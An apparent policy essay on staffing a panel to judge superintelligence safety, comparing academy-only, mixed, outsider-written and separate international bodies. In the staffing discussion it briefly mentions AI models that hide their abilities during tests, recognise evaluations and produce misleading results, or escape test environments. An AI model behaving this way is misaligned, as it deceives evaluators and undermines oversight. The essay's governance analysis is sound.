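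These results weaken the academies' case for relying on procedure. The academies use balance, review and disclosure to justify having people with interests on a committee, but Besley's group found that announcing such safeguards won back less than half of the trust lost when a company was involved. One safeguard was better than none, but adding more made no further difference. The study used a made-up research partnership, which lacked the academies' long record, and participants spent only a few minutes on the task. The academies' procedures may therefore well win back more trust, though nobody has measured how much more.

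Outsiders can increase trust as well as reduce it. Adding the Union of Concerned Scientists raised perceived fairness by 0.41 in one experiment and 0.27 in the other, whereas adding the university made no clear difference. I would not assume that a group campaigning to ban superintelligence would have the same effect, since the experiments used a nonprofit that people in a pilot survey had rated favourably.

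Political views also affect trust in experts. In Drummond and colleagues' data, among people two points more liberal than average on a seven-point ideology scale, trust that the board would be unbiased was about 0.9 points higher for the mostly academic board than for the mostly industry one. For people two points more conservative than average, the board's makeup made no difference. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, found that a scientist's party affiliation affected whether people wanted the scientist as an adviser. An academy that kept company researchers off its panel would therefore gain trust mainly among liberals.

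These experiments have a serious weakness as a guide to how people would react to a verdict on superintelligence, because participants judged the panel before it had decided anything. Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Industry‐Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate*, told people both who sat on an EPA board and what it had recommended. People still thought that boards dominated by industry scientists were keener to protect business, but composition had no effect on how legitimate they considered the board or how satisfied they were with it. Those judgments depended on the recommendation, and people preferred stricter ones.

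If the same holds for AI, a committee that found superintelligence not yet safe could include company researchers without losing much public trust. A committee that found it safe would have trouble persuading people, whoever its members were. But attitudes to pollution may not carry over to AI, because a prohibition could also deny people benefits they want.

AI researchers would also start from a lower level of trust than most scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how American adults saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought the scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted much less of people's opinion of AI scientists than of the other two groups. An academy's name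 might therefore raise trust in alignment researchers more than it would for experts in a better-liked field, and alignment researchers would add less to the academy's authority.

### When the committee disagrees

A dissent would do more damage to a report on superintelligence than to most academy reports, because under the Statement the prohibition can be lifted only if there is consensus. The National Academies let any committee member publish a dissent, and they have had to manage some painful disagreements.

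In 1979 the NAS released a report on the cancer risk from low doses of radiation, then stopped distributing it because some members of the committee that wrote it objected. The committee had good evidence about high doses, much of it from survivors of the atomic bombs, but disagreed about how to extrapolate to doses whose effects were too small to measure. Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, thought the risk fell in proportion to the dose. Harald Rossi, a physicist at Columbia, thought it fell much faster. A smaller group worked out a compromise, and in 1980 the academy published the report with dissents from both men.

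Experts on superintelligence would disagree in the same way about how far the behaviour of systems they can test predicts the behaviour of one they can't. The radiation committee's compromise was useful to regulators, who needed a number and could accept some uncertainty about it. The question in the Statement has a yes-or-no answer, so a compromise of that kind would not work.

The effect of a dissent depends greatly on which finding the dissenter rejects. Suppose ten members of a committee conclude that superintelligence will be safe and its two alignment researchers refuse to sign. Readers would reasonably ask what the ten knew that the two specialists did not, and I don't think anyone could honestly call the finding a broad scientific consensus. If the two specialists instead dissented from a finding that superintelligence was not yet safe, the prohibition would stay in place. Readers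 would discount the dissent if both worked for AI companies. They should take it more seriously if the specialists had nothing to gain, because then the academy would be overruling the people who knew most.

A dissent by elected members would do a different kind of harm, because the dissenters might know little about alignment and still get most of the headlines. In 1998 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the NAS, endorsed a petition against the Kyoto climate agreement. It came with an article laid out to look like a paper in the academy's own journal. The academy's Council had to announce that the petition had nothing to do with the academy and did not reflect the conclusions of its expert reports.

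The Council could do that because it had published reports on climate for years and many of its members knew the subject. On alignment it would have neither advantage. If a Nobel-winning physicist on the committee announced that the outside experts were exaggerating, the Council would have to choose between a famous colleague and people most members had never heard of. The academy's prestige would be on one side and its expertise in the subject on the other, so readers could no longer rely on its name to decide whom to believe.

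An academy can also decide not to publish a report. The cancelled report in Hilgartner's book revised the official recommendations on how much of each vitamin and mineral people should eat. In 1985 the committee and the academy's reviewers could not agree, partly over lower figures for vitamins A and C, and the academy's president, Frank Press, refused to release the report. So elected officers can stop outside experts from publishing a conclusion in the academy's name. This power is a safeguard against bad reports, but it would be hard to use quietly on superintelligence. Hilgartner found that insiders sometimes leaked academy deliberations to critics, and an alignment researcher who believed the academy was burying a warning would have a strong reason to do the same.

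## Four ways to staff a superintelligence safety panel

An academy that wanted to judge whether superintelligence is safe would have to choose between its own members and outside experts for each seat on its panel. Suppose Congress asked for a 15-person panel to assess whether companies can build superintelligence safely, and whether they will. The table lists the fields the panel would need and the number of seats for each.

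| Field | Seats | What the panel needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training methods | 3 | Judging whether training makes a model pursue what its developers intend |
| Interpretability | 2 | Checking what happens inside a model instead of trusting its answers |
| Testing of dangerous capabilities | 2 | Finding out what a model can do, even if it hides its abilities |
| Computer security | 1 | Judging whether a model could escape or a thief could copy it |
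| Formal verification | 1 | Knowing which safety claims could have a mathematical proof |
| Reliability engineering | 1 | Knowing how complicated systems fail |
| Risk analysis | 1 | Combining uncertain estimates without overstating their precision |
| Social science | 2 | Predicting how companies and governments behave in a race |
| Ethics and law | 2 | Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and what a verdict would do in law |

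The first three rows give seven seats to people who study advanced AI directly. The other eight seats go to fields in which academies have advised governments for decades. Other divisions would be just as reasonable. For example, someone who thinks the main danger is competition between companies would want more social scientists.

The counts below are illustrative. A seat counts as filled if the academy could probably find someone who has done original work in the field and has no conflict of interest under the National Academies' rule. The names only show what kind of person would fit. Any of these people might refuse, or have a financial tie that only the academies' confidential forms would reveal.

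### Elected members only

The first panel consists entirely of elected members of the three American academies, including international members.

| Field | Seats filled | Who could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training methods | 3 of 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Dan Jurafsky, Stuart Russell |
| Interpretability | 0 of 2 | Nobody obvious |
| Testing of dangerous capabilities | 0 of 2 | Nobody obvious |
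| Computer security | 1 of 1 | Shafi Goldwasser |
| Formal verification | 1 of 1 | Kenneth McMillan |
| Reliability engineering | 1 of 1 | Many safety engineers |
| Risk analysis | 1 of 1 | Many statisticians and engineers |
| Social science | 2 of 2 | Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, and psychologists |
| Ethics and law | 2 of 2 | Bioethicists and health lawyers from the medical academy |
| **Total** | **11 of 15** | |

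The total of eleven overstates how well the academies could staff the panel. Filling the three alignment seats would take nearly all of their alignment experts, so one refusal would leave a gap, and Bengio already has several similar jobs. He and Russell also signed the Statement. To balance them, staff would need members who know alignment but disagree with the Statement, and the academies have hardly any. Leaving out both signatories would cut the total to nine.

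The two seats for testing dangerous capabilities are the weakest. Under a looser standard, Christopher Manning, who has studied how language models represent grammar, might fill one of the interpretability seats, but no member is known for testing whether a model could build a weapon or break out of a test environment. The panel could read the companies' test reports but would struggle to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

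A Royal Society panel would have similar gaps. Philip Torr's work on fooling AI systems is fairly close to testing, but Ilya Sutskever, the Fellow with the most direct experience of aligning powerful models, runs an AI company and would have a conflict of interest.

### A mixed committee with a member in the chair

The National Academies would normally appoint a committee of both elected members and non-members. Elected members held 23% of the seats on their two AI committees of 2025, equivalent to three or four seats on a panel of 15. The example uses four elected members, one of whom, a safety engineer, chairs the panel.

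| Field | Seats filled | Where the people come from |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training methods | 2 of 3 | Universities and nonprofits |
| Interpretability | 2 of 2 | Universities and nonprofits |
| Testing of dangerous capabilities | 2 of 2 | METR and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Computer security | 1 of 1 | A university |
| Formal verification | 1 of 1 | Elected member |
| Reliability engineering | 1 of 1 | Elected member, in the chair |
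| Risk analysis | 1 of 1 | Elected member |
| Social science | 2 of 2 | An elected economist and an outside expert on industrial accidents |
| Ethics and law | 2 of 2 | Universities |
| **Total** | **14 of 15** | |

The number of AI seats filled doubles from three to six, because most alignment researchers work outside the frontier companies. The testing seats, which were hopeless to fill, become fairly easy, because a few people at METR and the UK institute have the rare experience of testing models before release without working for the company that made them. Staff would still have to check whether a nonprofit's free access to a company's models counted as research support.

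The third alignment seat, meant for somebody who knows the methods companies use now, stays empty. Current employees have a conflict of interest, and a former employee who could serve would know only the methods in use when she left. The academies could accept a current employee's conflict as unavoidable. That would be defensible with only one such member among 15, though critics would look for her influence in every paragraph on alignment.

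An academy member who chairs the panel should be able to run a meeting of people who disagree and notice when a specialist has avoided a question. Experience in safety engineering would help more with this than a Nobel Prize.

### Outside experts write, elected members sign

In the third design, outside experts fill all 15 seats and write the report. Five or six elected members then review it and, if they agree, sign it as the academy's conclusion. This goes further than the National Academies' current practice, in which reviewers comment on a draft without endorsing it.

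| Field | Writers without a conflict | Elected members who could check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training methods | 2 of 3 | Bengio, Jurafsky, Russell |
| Interpretability | 2 of 2 | Nobody obvious |
| Testing of dangerous capabilities | 2 of 2 | Nobody obvious |
| Computer security | 1 of 1 | Goldwasser |
| Formal verification | 1 of 1 | McMillan |
| Reliability engineering | 1 of 1 | Many |
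| Risk analysis | 1 of 1 | Many |
| Social science | 2 of 2 | Many |
| Ethics and law | 2 of 2 | Some |
| **Total** | **14 of 15** | |

The writers come from the same pool as the outsiders on a mixed committee, so the count is again 14. The weakness here is that the signatories would have to vouch for chapters on interpretability and testing that none of them could check.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A signatory who did not know how to detect this might approve a chapter because the test scores looked good.

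A careful signatory would probably refuse to sign a chapter she could not follow. The academy would then have to publish without her or cut the chapter. On a mixed committee, she could have spent a year asking the specialists questions before she had to decide.

This design offers a way around the conflict rule. The academy already exempts people who give presentations to a committee, and it could argue that the writers likewise only supplied material while the signatories made the findings. Company researchers could then fill the last writing seat and several others, but the charge that AI companies wrote the academy's report would be true.

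### A separate body: the International AI Safety Report

The fourth option is a body outside the academies. The academies would nominate people to it or review its work. Three recent assessments of AI show how such bodies choose their people.

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the UK also agreed to run the secretariat until the report found a long-term international home.

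Under the rules in the first edition of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, appointed the writers and senior advisers and had the final say on scope and wording. Each country at the summit nominated one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts. If the panel could not agree, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

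Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. It has much the same structure, though it says the writers and chair share full discretion over the content. It lists each contributor's affiliation.

| Group | Size | Elected academy members | Company employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Writers | 33 | None apparent | None at a frontier AI company |
| Senior advisers | 24 | At least 4 | None apparent |
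| Countries and organisations nominating the advisory panel | 32 | Not counted | At least 2 nominees on the July 2025 list |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 organisations | 2 academies took part | Not applicable |
| Industry reviewers | 18 companies | Not applicable | All |

The four senior advisers are Acemoglu, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Andrew Yao. Including the UK's engineering and humanities academies would add at least John McDermid, who works on software safety, and Helen Margetts, a political scientist. Fourteen of the 33 writers listed a university affiliation, and the rest mostly came from nonprofits, think tanks and research institutes, a mix roughly like that of the alignment field.

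The advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* was mostly officials and professors. The UK government's July 2025 list of members included the chief technology officer of Sony and the managing director of a Mexican firm. Everyone else worked for a government, a university, a research centre or an international organisation.

The Royal Society was one of the 30 civil society reviewers, along with the Mozilla Foundation, the RAND Corporation and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. They read a consolidated draft, as did companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate. The Society did not choose any of the writers and had no vote on the text. So the best-known international assessment of AI safety received almost no help from the academies as institutions.

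The most serious rebuff came from the US government. In July 2025, the advisory panel's list included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. By February 2026, the nominators were 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). The United States was not among them. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general.

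The choice of chair is also open to objection, because Bengio signed the Statement and appointed the people who wrote the assessment. But his appointees included Sayash Kapoor and, among the senior advisers, Arvind Narayanan, who both regard AI as a "normal technology", so he was not choosing only people who agreed with him.

### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

Singapore staffed its report by holding a two-day meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July and lists a steering committee of 14. At least three members belong to national academies (Bengio, Russell and Yao). The committee also includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading AI companies founded.

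The 94 named contributors include six researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and four from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. All contributed as individuals, and no academy had a formal role.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the membership, but an obvious one is that seven of the people in the report, including Max Tegmark on the steering committee, gave as an affiliation the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. The organisers also mostly stayed the same. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists eight planning committee members for the first report, and all eight were on the steering committee a year later.

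The mixture worked because the question was easy. Someone at OpenAI and someone who wants to ban OpenAI's main project can agree that interpretability needs more research, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether superintelligence will be safe.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most formal selection rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) called for 40 members with three-year terms. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and, if appointed, keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution lists no conflict that would disqualify a candidate.

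The UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries during a five-week open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates (Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

The selection criteria gave academies no role, but some academy members were selected. They include Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identifies two company employees, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The panel may include other academy members and company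 employees.

The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". An American official also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Ukraine abstained because the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UK voted for the list but urged the members to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

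Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made the most detailed criticism of the panel after its first report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not published declarations of its members' interests. They also thought that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its best-known members, and that it had not explained how it chose its topics. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

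Their complaint about disagreement is the most relevant to the Statement. The panel says its report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues say that this smooths over disputes the panel exists to document. The Statement uses almost the same words for its condition. If a panel reported a "broad consensus" that superintelligence was safe, readers would not know whether two members or 15 had doubts.

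### A fourth model in Brussels

The European Union has a body with more alignment knowledge than the UN's. Its AI law created a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the officials who enforce the law and can alert them to dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission says that most of the experts are academics and the others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The panel includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Alessandro Abate, who works on formal verification at Oxford, so its members could fill several of the seats described above.

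The Commission also publishes the experts' declarations of interest, as the Umeå researchers wanted the UN to do. The panel can move quickly, and it held a special meeting in October 2026 on incidents in which people lost control of AI models. It is the most encouraging staffing example of the four bodies because it found 60 independent people to serve.

Many of the same people appear in several of these bodies. Bengio is in all four. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are on the UN panel and advised on the International AI Safety Report, and Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang advised on that report and helped steer the Singapore meeting. If academies chose nominees for a fifth body, they might well pick the same people, in which case its agreement with the other four would add little evidence.

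None of the four gave academies the power to nominate anyone, but academies have reviewed a similar body. In 2010, after readers had found errors in a report by the UN's climate panel, the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national academies, to examine how the panel worked. The council reported in under six months. Its recommendations included a conflict-of-interest policy, which the climate panel adopted the next year. The task suited the reviewers because they examined procedures and did not redo the climate science. An academy that knows little about alignment could review a superintelligence panel in the same way.

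### The 15 seats in a separate body

The last example is a hypothetical standing body that recruits internationally and pays its members a salary for three years. Academies nominate candidates in the fields they know and later review the body's procedures. The body fills its seats for AI specialists through an open call.

| Field | Seats filled | Who finds the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training methods | 3 of 3 | Open call |
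| Interpretability | 2 of 2 | Open call |
| Testing of dangerous capabilities | 2 of 2 | Open call and government institutes |
| Computer security and formal verification | 2 of 2 | Academies |
| Reliability engineering and risk analysis | 2 of 2 | Academies |
| Social science | 2 of 2 | Academies |
| Ethics and law | 2 of 2 | Academies and bar associations |
| **Total** | **15 of 15** | |

The panel fills all its seats because it pays a salary. A company researcher might resign and sell her shares to take a three-year job, but hardly anyone would do that for an unpaid committee that meets ten times. If members served part-time, as UN panel members do, the likely count would fall back to 14.

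The two testing seats are the weakest, even though qualified people would be available, because testers need access to unreleased models. The UN panel has two American members, two Chinese members and a Russian. American companies and the US government would hesitate to show their most capable unreleased models to a group like that. The testers might then have to work from public versions, which often have safeguards that hide what the underlying model can do.

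### How the four compare

| | Elected members only | Mixed committee | Outsiders write, members sign | Separate body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats filled without a conflict | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| AI seats filled | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Technical command | Poor | Good | Good for writers, poor for signatories | Best, if it gets access to models |
| Independence | Good on money, but two of three alignment specialists signed the Statement | Good, with pressure to admit one conflict | Good if staff resist using company writers | Depends on the body's own rules |
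| Speed | About three years | About three years | Perhaps one year | Slow to create, then fast |
| Standing with governments | High in Washington, open to attack on competence | High in Washington | Uncertain | Wide abroad, poor in Washington |

Speed depends more on procedure than on staffing. The committee on AI and work took about three years, and a panel of elected members that followed the same steps would take just as long. The International AI Safety Report was much quicker. It was announced in November 2023, with an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). Updates also appear between editions, including a second one in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A chair who can settle disputes alone saves a lot of time, but the report then lacks the committee agreement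 that gives an academy report much of its authority.

A new body can work quickly once it exists, but setting it up takes time. In September 2024, world leaders agreed to create the UN panel. The General Assembly set its rules 11 months later and appointed the members in February 2026. The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. Governments could instead give the job to an existing body, but the Report does not make policy recommendations and the UN panel must not prescribe policy. Governments would have to change those terms before either could deliver a verdict with legal force.

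An international body's weakest point is its standing with governments. The UN's report says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. China supported the UN panel, but the US voted against it. American lawmakers who wanted to keep or lift a prohibition would have little use for a verdict from a panel their own government had opposed. Elsewhere, an international body might be more useful than any national academy. The UN's report says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they have to rely on somebody else's assessment.

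For a study requested by Congress, the mixed committee is probably the best of the four as they stand. If the two Statement signatories leave, it has more than twice as many unconflicted AI specialists as the elected-only panel, and it does not depend on people signing a text they can't follow. The separate body has better people on paper, but someone would have to create it and persuade Washington to listen.

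### Changes that would move the result

The number of seats that can't be filled without a conflict of interest depends heavily on how staff describe the AI seats. If they require all five alignment and interpretability members to know the companies' current methods from the inside, the mixed committee can fill only 10 of its 15 seats without a conflict, leaving the two testers as its only AI specialists. Paid leave with shares placed in trust is meant for this situation. It could allow all five seats to be filled, which is a bigger difference than any other change would make.

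But it would not work under the present rule. A researcher on leave is still an employee, and shares in a trust still belong to the person who put them there. Even with a blind trust, where the owner cannot see what the trustee does, she knows which shares she put in. US government ethics rules therefore treat the original shares as the official's own until the trustee has sold them.

In a stronger version, the researcher would resign and an independent fund would buy her shares at a price set before the panel began work, so the verdict could not make her richer or poorer. She might still hope to return to the company, so the fund could also pay her for a year after the report appeared. This would be awkward if the fund's donors had views about superintelligence. It would also be expensive, but for five people the expense seems small compared with the harm a wrong verdict could do.

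Non-voting technical advisers would be easier to arrange. Two or three company researchers could sit in on meetings, explain current methods and answer questions. The panel's report would print their names, employers and shareholdings. Advisers from competing companies would be better, because each would have a reason to point out what the others left out.

Company advisers help only if the panel can judge what they say. The six AI specialists on the mixed committee could question them closely, so the advisers would supply most of the expertise missing from the empty seat. The elected-only panel would have nobody in its interpretability or testing seats, so its members would mostly have to trust what the companies told them. That would be worse than having no advisers, because the companies' view would enter the report under the academy's name.

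Published dissents would not help fill the panel's seats, and National Academies committee members can already write them. The voting rule also matters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that a council could approve an international AI panel's final report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. On a panel of 15, that would be ten votes, so the eight members from other fields and two AI specialists could declare superintelligence safe over the objections of the other five specialists.

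A better rule would count the two groups separately. The panel would report how many of the seven AI specialists and how many of the other eight members agreed with each main finding, and a finding of safety would need a large majority in both groups. This adds no expense and works in every design except the one where elected members sign alone. It would make a verdict of "safe" much harder to reach.
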